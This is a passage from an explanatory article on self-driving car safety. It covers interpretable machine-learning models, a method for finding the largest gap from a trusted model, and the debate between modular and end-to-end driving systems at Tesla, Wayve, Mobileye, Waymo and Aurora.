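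The Waymo case also shows that the right threshold can change within an afternoon. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a wrong move at a dark signal and a loss of 1 to a quick remote check. By Chow's rule, the car should request a check whenever its chance of error exceeds 1%. Once a backlog has formed and each check blocks a lane for several minutes, the loss from a check might be 10, and the car should request one only above 10%. With a fixed threshold, the cars keep requesting checks at the rate that created the backlog.

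Waymo's planned fix is to give its cars information about power outages so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". Knowing that a whole district has lost power might remove real uncertainty about a dark signal, so the car would need less help. Or the change might simply make the car accept more risk before asking for help. Waymo has not published results that would distinguish these possibilities. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reported that city supervisors doubted the company was ready for another emergency.

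A company can notice excess doubt much more easily than missed warnings. Every unnecessary request enters a log, and on December 20 the stalled cars were visible to the whole city within hours. A missed warning leaves no entry, and if the road ahead is clear, nobody learns of it. Engineers have to search for such cases, for example by replaying trips in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead and checking whether it issued an alert. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing even the crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

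## Which models can developers read, and what does readability cost?

A reliability estimate does not help with mistakes that the model makes confidently. If developers can read the model's logic, they may find such mistakes before the car is on the road. Several families of models have logic that developers can read, and each makes some checks easy by limiting what the model can learn.

### Rules, trees and points

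A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that a computer learns from data. The first statement that applies gives the answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from one Florida county, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 facts about each person.

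A developer can read the whole list in a minute, look for absurd rules and notice what is missing. This list, for example, has no rule that uses the seriousness of the latest crime. A developer can check a small decision tree in the same way. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the developer can list every possible output and the conditions that lead to it.

The traditional way to build a tree adds one question at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that moment. Rudin warns that this can produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer methods look for the model $f$ with the lowest value of

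$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size of } f$$

Here the size might be the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm behind the Florida list eliminates most candidates by proving that they can't be the best. It finished in under a minute.

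A scoring system adds up points, as doctors do when they estimate a patient's risk of a stroke. In one of Rudin's examples, a score of 0 means a 27% risk of arrest within three years, a score of 1 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 73%. The system adds a point for each of four facts, such as two or more earlier arrests, and subtracts one for people released at 40 or older. A developer can check whether each fact changes the risk in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount.

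### Curves and directions

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It is easy to check, but it can't learn that ten metres matter more when an obstacle is 15 metres away than when it is 150 metres away. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(\hat y) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $g$ is a fixed conversion, such as from a probability to the logarithm of its odds. The developer can plot each curve separately. In a braking model, the curve for distance should fall steadily as the obstacle gets further away, so a bump at 40 metres would stand out.

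Separate curves can't show that distance matters more at high speed. Designers therefore often add surfaces for a few pairs of inputs, such as distance and speed, which a developer can inspect as contour maps.

A monotone model can move its output in only one direction as a given input rises. For example, engineers can build in the rule that a closer obstacle never reduces braking, and the rule holds even if the rest of the model is hard to follow. If the model is monotone in every input, its highest and lowest outputs over any range of inputs lie at opposite corners of that range, so a developer can find both by checking two cases. Engineers have to be sure that the direction is right everywhere, because a monotone model can't learn an exception.

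### Two inputs at a time

Siemens engineers were working on the same problem in the 2000s. Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann argue in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* that when a wrong decision can't be undone, good results on the available data are not enough, and developers also need to know what the model does with inputs the data don't cover. The paper shows a standard black-box classifier that sorts its data acceptably but changes its answer for no reason in a region with no data. This fault is visible on a plot when the model has two inputs, but with twenty it would probably stay hidden.

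Developers can combine several small models, each using only two or three of the inputs, so that an expert can look at a plot of each one. They also choose one class that no model may get wrong in training. If a safety device must never fire unnecessarily, for example, the first model finds as many of the cases that need firing as it can without including any that don't. The next model works on the cases the first one missed, and the device fires if any model indicates that it should.

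In a demonstration with three inputs, the method had to detect 150 cases and leave 100 others alone. The first small model missed 53 of the 150, and adding a second cut the misses to four. When the engineers reversed the requirement and allowed no misses, two-input models couldn't solve the problem, so the engineers had to combine two of the original inputs into a new one. They report that a version of the method is in use in automotive safety electronics.

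Readable rules can also show where a prediction is safe to trust. In *From Explainable to Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Narteni, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) looked for ranges of inputs in which a dangerous outcome never occurred, using data on collisions in vehicle platoons and on physical fatigue, which body sensors recorded in 15 people during simulated factory work. For fatigue, two simple limits on how people moved excluded every tired case, but they also excluded 80% of the rested ones, which a device relying on these limits would have to treat as doubtful. The lack of errors is also weak evidence that the limits are safe, because the many rows of data come from only 15 people and so contain far fewer independent cases.

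### The largest gap from a trusted model

A developer who reads a model still has to decide which parts of it to worry about. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, automate part of this by comparing a new model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already trust. The reference might be a long-established formula, a model that experts have checked, or an earlier version with a good record in use. The maximum deviation is the largest gap between the two:

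$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\bigl(f(x), f_0(x)\bigr)$$

$D$ measures the gap between two outputs, and the certification set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input the model could receive. Unlikely inputs count as much as common ones. For a medical model, the set might include a body temperature of 27°C.

Suppose engineers have a trusted braking tree with three leaves:

- if the obstacle is closer than 20 metres, brake at 100%
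- if it is further away and the car's speed is at least 15 metres per second, brake at 60%
- if it is further away and the car is slower than that, do not brake

They train a new tree, also with three leaves:

- if the car's speed is below 10 metres per second, brake at 10%
- if it is faster and the obstacle is closer than 30 metres, brake at 70%
- if it is faster and the obstacle is further away, brake at 20%

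The certification set contains infinitely many inputs, covering every distance up to 100 metres and every speed up to 30 metres per second. Each tree gives the same output throughout a leaf, so the gap between the two trees' outputs is constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. Each tree has three leaves, which makes nine pairs, but two of these are impossible. For example, no obstacle is both closer than 20 metres and at least 30 metres away.

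| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Trusted tree | New tree | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 20 | under 10 | 100% | 10% | 90 |
| under 20 | 10 or more | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| 20 to 30 | 15 or more | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| 30 or more | 15 or more | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 20 or more | under 10 | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 20 to 30 | 10 to 15 | 0% | 70% | 70 |
| 30 or more | 10 to 15 | 0% | 20% | 20 |

The maximum deviation is exactly 90 points. When the car is slow and the obstacle is close, the new tree hardly brakes. It would release the brakes during an emergency stop as soon as the speed fell below 10 metres per second. This failure could go unnoticed in an average over test data, because if only five of 10,000 test cases fell in that region, they would add less than 0.05 points to the average gap.

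The 70-point gap is different because the new tree may be better. At 12 metres per second, the trusted tree waits until the obstacle is 20 metres away. If the brakes take a second to respond, the car covers 12 metres and needs another 10 to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The new tree starts braking at 30 metres. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. In one of their tests, on mortgage data, a new additive model leaned towards approving applicants who had asked for preapproval, even when their debts were too high for the trusted tree. In another part of the data, the tree gave everyone the same probability, while the new model varied its answers sensibly.

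Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have at most a million pairs of leaves, which a computer can check quickly. An additive model that sums ten curves, each with 100 steps, has $100^{10}$ combinations of steps. But if the inputs can vary independently, the highest possible total is the sum of each curve's highest step, so the computer looks at only 1,000 steps. To compare the model with a trusted tree, the computer finds the model's highest and lowest totals within each leaf. The tree's prediction is constant there, so the largest gap must occur at one of those totals.

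Both shortcuts have limits. When surfaces share an input such as distance, the distance that gives the highest value on one may give a low value on another, so adding up their separate maximums gives only an upper limit on the total. Letting the inputs vary independently also allows combinations that can't happen, such as a stationary car with spinning wheels on a dry road, and the largest gap may occur at one of these.

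A random forest averages many trees, and their overlapping regions are usually too numerous to list. Wei and colleagues instead calculate lower and upper limits on the deviation, and these limits tighten as the search continues. In a test on income data, the upper limit fell as they added trees, so a model too complex to read in practice can still pass a useful check. They had no comparable method for neural networks. Existing tools for verifying neural networks mostly examine one network at a time, in a small neighbourhood around each input.

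Engineers can also limit the deviation in advance. They fit a short formula that experts can verify, add a flexible model to improve accuracy, and cap how far the combined output may move from the formula. Like the search for the largest gap, this requires a trusted reference. Engineers can write such a formula for braking, but not for recognising pedestrians in raw images.

### Is the accuracy penalty a myth?

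Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes with explanations attached. She says that, contrary to a common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, particularly on structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or speed.

Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, accuracy differed by at most 1% between algorithms. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations. Readable models were just as accurate, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

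She also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Data are finite, so many different models may fit them almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. For example, if a model gets 90% of 1,000 test cases right, its true accuracy is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, so many models with similar scores may be equally accurate. The argument makes a good readable model likely but not certain, and it weakens as data accumulate. With a million test cases, the uncertainty is about 0.06 points, so a readable model that scores 2 points lower really is less accurate.

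Rudin accepts that finding a readable model takes more computing and expert time than training a black box, but she considers this effort small compared with the consequences of using a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. She suggests that organisations introducing a black box should at least have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### What the comparisons show

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several kinds of model on six tables, and the results show how much the answer depends on the data. Results for two of the tables appear below. The bike-rental column gives the typical error in the number of rentals, where lower is better. The diabetes column gives the AUROC, here the chance that the model scores a random person with diabetes above a random person without it.

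| Model | Bike rentals, error | Diabetes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 142 | 82.5% |
| Single decision tree | 59 | 65.6% |
| One curve per input | 100 | 82.9% |
| Curves plus surfaces for pairs | 49 | 83.1% |
| 15 simplified surfaces | 66 | 82.4% |

On the diabetes data, the simplest model is within a point of the best. On the bike data, its error is almost three times the best model's, probably because the inputs interact strongly. For example, the hour of the day affects rentals differently on workdays and at weekends. The single tree did poorly on the diabetes data, but this is weak evidence about small trees because Koike used default settings, which let a tree grow very large. Rudin similarly objects to comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a modern neural network.

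*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, testing 16 readable methods on 216 tables of data. For predicting a number, additive models with boosted curves and short formulas found by automatic search did best. For choosing between two classes, no method was consistently ahead, and the properties of the data didn't reliably predict which would do best. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train. The study didn't include black-box models, but Billa and colleagues cite another comparison as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

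*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, generally do better than deep networks on tabular data, so they are usually the stronger black-box models to compare against.

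Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for many tabular datasets, but a developer has to test both kinds of model to know whether it holds for a particular one. For images, by contrast, Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains, but argues that developers can build some readability into the network. Her example network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the black-box network its designers derived it from.

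In this design, a person can see which parts the network compared and how much each counted towards the answer. But the network computes the similarities from features that nobody can read, so a developer can't tell why it scores two patches as similar. It might match a dark coat to a dark bin for reasons that the pictures don't show. Interpretability matters at least as much for images as for tables. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition.

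### When a readable model stops being readable

A model from any family in this group becomes unreadable if it grows large enough. A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, which a developer could check in about 17 hours at one minute each. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million, which would take about two years without a break. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, asks whether a system with 100,000 logical rules is still more transparent than a probabilistic network with 100,000 nodes.

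Additive models have a similar problem, since their curves can be both numerous and jagged. Koike argues that the surfaces learned by popular methods are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. The simplified model in the table restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or valley. It is somewhat less accurate than the model with unrestricted surfaces, but a developer has only 15 simple plots to inspect.

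Rudin points out that a large set of rules can still give a short reason for a single decision. A bank with hundreds of rules for refusing loans only needs to show a rejected customer the rule that applied. This helps the customer, but it doesn't help a developer find a bad rule that no applicant has triggered yet.

A person can't review a decision tree with a million leaves, but a program can compare it exactly with a small trusted tree. Developers can therefore use a larger tree if they have a good reference model and only need to read the regions where the two differ most.

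### Do people catch mistakes in a model they can read?

The benefit of a readable model depends on how people use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and the two versions almost always made identical predictions. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, even though the model was usually more accurate than they were.

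The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in a fourth, but not among participants who were told that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment.

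These results apply most directly to untrained users who judge one case at a time, such as a driver watching a car's predictions. The study didn't test experts, and a developer has a different task, which is to search all possible inputs for those the model will get wrong. The researchers did this themselves when they saw from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and used that to design the apartment that fooled it. They say this analysis would have been harder with a black box. This small example matches how Salay and Czarnecki expected a developer to find bad logic.

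Uber's tracking rule in the Tempe crash suggests that expertise may not remove the problem entirely. A reviewer faced with fifty curves might also miss the one that matters. In the apartment experiment, the message helped because it pointed to what was unusual. A list of the regions where a new model differs most from a trusted one might help a developer in the same way. To test this, researchers could plant faults in readable and unreadable models, give both to engineers, and count how many faults they find in each.

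### Where a car can use readable models

Readable models work best in the parts of a car where the inputs are few and each has a meaning, such as diagnostics. If a model detects a sticking brake from a table of wheel speeds, temperatures and pedal positions, a mechanic can judge each of its rules. Wei and colleagues describe a similar case in semiconductor factories, where engineers want decision trees because they have to explain process failures to their superiors.

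Readable models also suit limits on the car's actions. The largest steering angle that a car allows should fall as its speed rises, so engineers can use a monotone curve and check it at a glance. Readable models can handle much of the decision logic too. Once other software has listed nearby objects with their distances and speeds, a small tree or an additive model can decide when to brake. The earlier braking example, with one threshold for slowing down and another for braking, is already a short rule list. Some decisions will need more than these models. Merging into dense traffic, for example, depends on how several drivers react to each other, and additive models handle such interactions poorly.

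Readable models fail at perception. A colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, and none of them means anything alone. A decision tree might test whether a certain pixel is bright, but that pixel may show a pedestrian's coat in one frame and the road in the next. Rudin acknowledges that using fewer inputs, which makes a model of tabular data readable, doesn't help here. The comparisons by Koike and by Billa and colleagues used only tabular data, so their results don't carry over to a pedestrian detector.

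A readable braking model therefore depends on a detector that developers can't read. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the list of objects it passes to the braking model won't include that pedestrian. Not braking is the correct output for that list, so a developer who checks every leaf of the tree will find nothing wrong.

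## Should a self-driving system be one network or a set of inspectable parts?

Developers can't follow how a neural network detects a pedestrian, but if the system outputs a list of detected objects, they can check whether the pedestrian is on it. Such a list is a structured intermediate output, a human-readable result that later stages of the system use. Self-driving companies disagree about how much their software should rely on such outputs. Some prefer to train one network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking.

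### Three designs, two of them called end-to-end

The oldest design uses separate modules. One detects objects, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path, and a fourth converts the path into steering and braking. Engineers program or train each module separately, and each module passes a fixed set of facts to the next, such as the type, position and speed of every object.

A jointly trained network can keep stages with distinct jobs but connect them with embeddings, lists of numbers that acquire their meaning during training and that people can't read directly. It also outputs objects, lanes or traffic-light colours in readable form. When the final path is wrong, the training algorithm works backwards from the error and adjusts every stage, including those that process the camera images.

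A single network takes in video and other sensor data and returns a path or driving commands. It doesn't have to produce a list of objects as an intermediate step.

Companies use "end-to-end" both for a single network and for separate stages trained together. In *AI Transparency*, an article for the self-driving truck company Aurora, Bagnell (2024) notes that some engineers use the term for any system whose training signal can reach every part, even if the parts have separate tasks. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov likewise says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the phrase describes how a system is trained, not how it is structured. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label whether developers can inspect the system.

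### Why did the truck stay at the green light?

Bagnell gives the example of a vehicle that fails to move at a green light. If the system has readable intermediate outputs, engineers can work through a series of questions:

- Did it detect the traffic light at all?
- Did it misread the colour?
- Did it wrongly predict that another driver was about to run a red light?
- Did it make a bad decision from correct information?

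Each cause of an error needs a different repair. If the system misread the colour of a traffic light, engineers collect images of similar lights, retrain the stage that reads colour, and test it on those images. Bagnell argues that with a single network that outputs only driving commands, they can only find more training data, retrain the network and hope the error goes away.

He also argues that separate checks need far less test data. Suppose the light reader has to handle 60 combinations of colour, weather and distance, the traffic predictor 200 arrangements of other vehicles, and the planner 50 road layouts. Testing the three separately takes 310 cases, compared with 60 × 200 × 50 = 600,000 for testing one network on every combination.

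Testing stages separately saves work only where the stages don't affect each other. A lorry can hide a traffic light, so engineers still have to test some combinations. Faults can also lie in the connection between stages. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had separate stages and discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Tests of path prediction on objects with steady labels would have missed that fault, but the separate stages let investigators find it afterwards from the recorded labels and predictions.

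Inspecting the output of each stage also doesn't show how the stage produced it. Bagnell compares the system to a person who can say "I thought the light was red" but can't explain why. Engineers can learn which stage failed but may still not know what in the image caused the error.

### The mathematical case for parts

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) states the argument about data as a theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both work at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems. They start from the problem behind the rule of three, that confirming a very low failure rate takes a huge number of examples. They see no way around this for an end-to-end system.

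A modular system can do better when a failure requires several things to go wrong together. Take the part that prevents collisions with other vehicles. It fails when a vehicle is in a dangerous position, which is event $z_2$, and the detector misses it, which is event $z_1$:

$$P[\text{failure}] = P[z_2]\;P[z_1 \mid z_2]$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than any other vehicle, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to detect. The failure rate is then at most the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous position multiplied by the probability that the detector misses a vehicle, and engineers can measure each probability separately. A rare type of tractor is far more likely to appear on the roadside than directly ahead, so a detector that must find every vehicle in view is tested on many more of these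 tractors than a network judged only on its steering.

More generally, they call one event $c$-approximately independent of others if those others raise its probability by at most a factor of $c$. If a failure requires $T$ such events at once, then

$$P[\text{failure}] \;\le\; c^{\,T}\prod_{t=1}^{T} P[z_t]$$

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would be enough to support this bound at 95% confidence. A direct test would need about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ examples.

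They then extend the bound to the whole system. Let $g_1, \dots, g_k$ be the failures of its $k$ parts. If all the parts work at the same time at least half the time, then

$$P[\text{system fails}] \;\le\; 2\sum_{j=1}^{k} P[g_j] \;+\; P[\text{system fails} \mid \text{all parts work}]$$

The result depends heavily on the sensors' misses being nearly independent. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss one vehicle in a million. If heavy spray affects both, so that the radar misses 5% of the vehicles the camera misses, then $c$ is 50 and both miss one vehicle in 20,000.

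Checking this assumption from data takes as many vehicles as directly testing the two sensors together. To show that the radar misses at most one in 1,000 of the vehicles that the camera misses, engineers need about 3,000 camera misses, all caught by the radar, and collecting them takes about 3 million vehicles. The saving in test data therefore comes from what engineers already know, such as the different physics of radar and cameras, and the bound is only as reliable as that knowledge.

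The assumption about dangerous positions can also fail. A lorry lying on its side across the lane is an unusual sight, and drivers almost always encounter it in a dangerous position.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the last term, the chance that the system fails when every part works, as close to zero. They give a tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But the term also covers every case in which the car drives badly even though each module meets its specification. Tesla's argument against modules amounts to a claim that this term is large.

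The bound supports the case for redundancy at least as much as the case for readable stages. A single network with an independent radar brake could get the same benefit from multiplying small probabilities, if the two rarely fail together.

Newer theory makes the gap look smaller, though it concerns models that produce an answer step by step, not cars. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), if training includes the correct intermediate steps, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. If training includes only the final answer, the number grows at most in proportion to the steps, much more slowly than exponentially. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the end-to-end task needs no examples while the individual step needs many, because every version of the step leads to the same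 final answer. Similarly, a car should stop for any vehicle blocking its lane, so a module that learns to tell vans from minibuses may use labelled data that the driving decision doesn't need.

### What a list of objects leaves out

Tesla switched from separate modules to one network a few years ago, although the modules were easier to debug. In a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, its head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), argued first that programmers can't write down what people want from a driver. In one of his examples, a car on a two-way road comes to a large puddle. Entering the oncoming lane is usually dangerous, but the road ahead is visibly empty, so going around is the sensible choice. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through puddles and another to entering oncoming lanes, and the two would have to give the right answer in every situation.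 A network can learn the trade-off from how people drive.

He also showed a Tesla waiting for the last chicken in a group to cross a road, and another backing up and going around some geese that weren't crossing. On a motorway, a car ahead began to spin, and the Tesla braked fairly hard before the other car had hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. Tesla chose these clips, so they show that the network can do these things but not how often it does.

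Elluswamy's second argument is that the interface between perception and planning loses information. A module that reports "pedestrian, 30 metres, walking" leaves out the person's glance towards the road. It may also leave out its uncertainty, which he says is very hard to carry through a whole chain of modules. Anyone who wants a planner to use reliability estimates has to solve this problem.

Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, a paper from the British company Wayve, write that a system with a hand-made list of categories may misinterpret a pedestrian walking a bicycle. This resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software kept switching the woman's label between such categories. A single network wouldn't have needed a label to slow down for her, although it might also have failed if few people in its training data crossed the road that way.

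The third argument is that joint training improves the whole system for the task that matters. Engineers who train a detector separately reward it for finding every object equally well. In a jointly trained system, a mistake that leads to bad driving changes the detector more than one that doesn't affect driving. Tesla says the training signal flows "all the way from controls to sensor inputs" (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). This is a good argument against separately trained modules, but it doesn't favour a single network over jointly trained stages, which get the same signal.

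Elluswamy adds that a single network performs about the same amount of computation on every frame, so its response time is predictable, while branching code may take longer in complicated scenes.

### Who decides how cautious the car is?

Mobileye's leaders, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, accept part of Tesla's case. *Autonomous decisions* (2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias arises because a fixed description of the surroundings may be too limited to represent everything that matters. A network without such a description avoids that limit but has higher variance, so it needs much more data to do well on new scenes. They argue that engineers can reduce the bias by adding a subsystem that bypasses the description.

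In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) don't accept that learned judgement is an advantage. They consider a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a slower car is safer if a child runs out but holds up everyone behind. They want companies to state how they strike this balance so that the public can have a say in it. Someone can read and change an explicit speed rule, whereas a network trained on human driving learns whatever balance those drivers struck.

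Human drivers also have habits that a car should not copy, such as rolling through stop signs. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out that Tesla had to remove such examples from its training data. Human judgement that used to go into writing code now goes into choosing data. They think mistakes may be harder to find there than in code, which engineers have established methods for checking.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's remaining objection is that data alone may improve a network too slowly. Mobileye's target with carmakers is one failure in ten million hours of driving. Suppose a network fails once in a million hours, and its failures come from 1,000 rare situations that each occur once in a billion hours. Engineers then have to fix about 900 of them to meet the target. A million cars driving an hour a day would at first meet one such situation a day. The work would take about six years, not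 the roughly three they estimate, because the remaining situations turn up less often as engineers fix the others.

Tesla's fleet collects more than that. Teslarati reported 500 years of driving per day, or about 4.4 million hours, which would cut the time to about a year and a half if every hour could reveal a failure. But with 10,000 situations that are each ten times rarer, it would take over 14 years. Mobileye's authors acknowledge that nobody knows how the rare cases are distributed. The arithmetic also applies to a modular system whose developers fix failures one at a time. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a software agent that searches for failures instead of waiting for them.

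### Readable outputs on the side

Tesla doesn't quite fit Bagnell's picture of engineers who can only retrain and hope. Elluswamy says that its engineers can prompt the driving network to explain a decision in words or to produce other outputs, including nearby objects, traffic lights, road edges and a three-dimensional map of occupied space. They can also replay an old failure in a learned simulator to check whether a new version handles it.

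Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that a network can have one output for driving and another for surrounding objects and still count as end-to-end. The object output also helps with training, because it lets the network learn from every strange vehicle on the roadside. Their 2016 paper attributed this advantage to modules.

But the side outputs are weaker evidence than a module's outputs. In a strictly modular car, the planner receives only the object list, so if the list is right and the planner responds correctly to it, the car drives correctly. In Tesla's design the list is a by-product, and Elluswamy says that only the control actions matter in the car. The network could output a pedestrian in the right place and still not brake, or brake for a reason that none of its readable outputs show. Finding an error on the list is useful to engineers, but a correct list doesn't show that the network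 will drive correctly.

Wayve defends a single network on similar grounds. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that it was reasonable to call these networks uninterpretable five or ten years ago but that engineers now have good tools for understanding them. He considers it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to have a single line of code that caused each outcome. He also argues that combining hand-written rules with a learned driver often gives "the worst of both worlds". His main evidence for one network is how easily it transfers to new cities and cars. Wayve began driving in Tokyo in a Nissan that was new to the company, and gave journalists rides there about four months later. Fast transfer benefits a company that wants to supply many carmakers, but a press ride is weak evidence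 about rare failures.

Hawke and colleagues at Wayve wrote that a learned driver must be able to separate the causes of a failure, which they listed as an unsolved problem at the time. Their example was a car that runs a traffic light, either because it took the light to be meant for another lane or because bad weather hid it. This is nearly the same as Bagnell's green-light problem, which suggests that the two companies disagree less about what engineers need to know than about how to find it out.

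Norihiko Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's network now also outputs a map of safe paths. Nissan, a customer, was still assessing the system. Nissan's technology chief called Wayve's system the most advanced but said it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks and robotaxis, describes its system in *Redefining safety* as end-to-end trained and "fully interpretable", and says it can show exactly why it made a decision. According to the 2022 launch announcement in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, the system was modular and produced readable intermediate results. If that is still true, "end-to-end" describes how Waabi trains the system, and the two claims are compatible. But readable intermediate results can show only where a decision went wrong, not exactly why a module misread an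 image, so "fully interpretable" is an overstatement.

Waabi is therefore closer to Aurora than its marketing implies. FreightWaves' *Dueling approaches to AI in autonomous trucking* presented the two as rivals, one hybrid and one end-to-end. When Aurora bought the Uber unit that had developed the Tempe car, Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, was that unit's chief scientist.

### Waymo's middle design

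Waymo rejects both a single network and a large collection of specialised modules. It began with the modules, including one to detect pedestrians and another to notice when a light turned green. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo wrote that such "modular spaghetti" becomes impossible to maintain at scale, and that a single network risks failures nobody can explain.

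Its present system has three main learned parts, which the company set out in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reacts quickly.
- A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, for example, it can prompt the car to take another route.
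- A decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

Embeddings pass between the system's three parts, so the decoder can use details that no engineer thought to include in an object description. The training signal runs through all three parts. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements such as lanes in compact, readable form. Understanding AI points out that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the encoder listed everything.

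A separate validation layer in the car then checks every path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This partly fills the gap left by side outputs. If the decoder proposes a path through a pedestrian who is on the object list, the layer can reject the path regardless of how the decoder produced it.

If the encoder misses the pedestrian, the protection is less certain. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't explain in either post whether it detects objects itself or relies on the driver's list. Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based", using techniques such as reinforcement learning, so developers may be able to read the limits it enforces but not how it judges collision risk.

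General Motors has described a similar design, in which readable objects and maps feed both the part that generates paths and the guardrails. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, also distinguishes this design from a simpler one in which engineers put guardrails around a single network. He argues that guardrails can stop a bad path but don't make it easier for engineers to find out why the network proposed it.

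Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, says that Aurora also encodes firm traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, and lets its system learn the rest from expert drivers. He predicted that companies with a single network would end up patching its output with code, one failure at a time. There is some sign of this at Wayve, whose published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI found no details of how it works. Mobileye has moved the other way, adding some end-to-end learning to its purpose-built algorithms while still dividing driving into sensing, planning and acting (Mobileye, *Compound AI*, 2025).

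### Claims without a shared test

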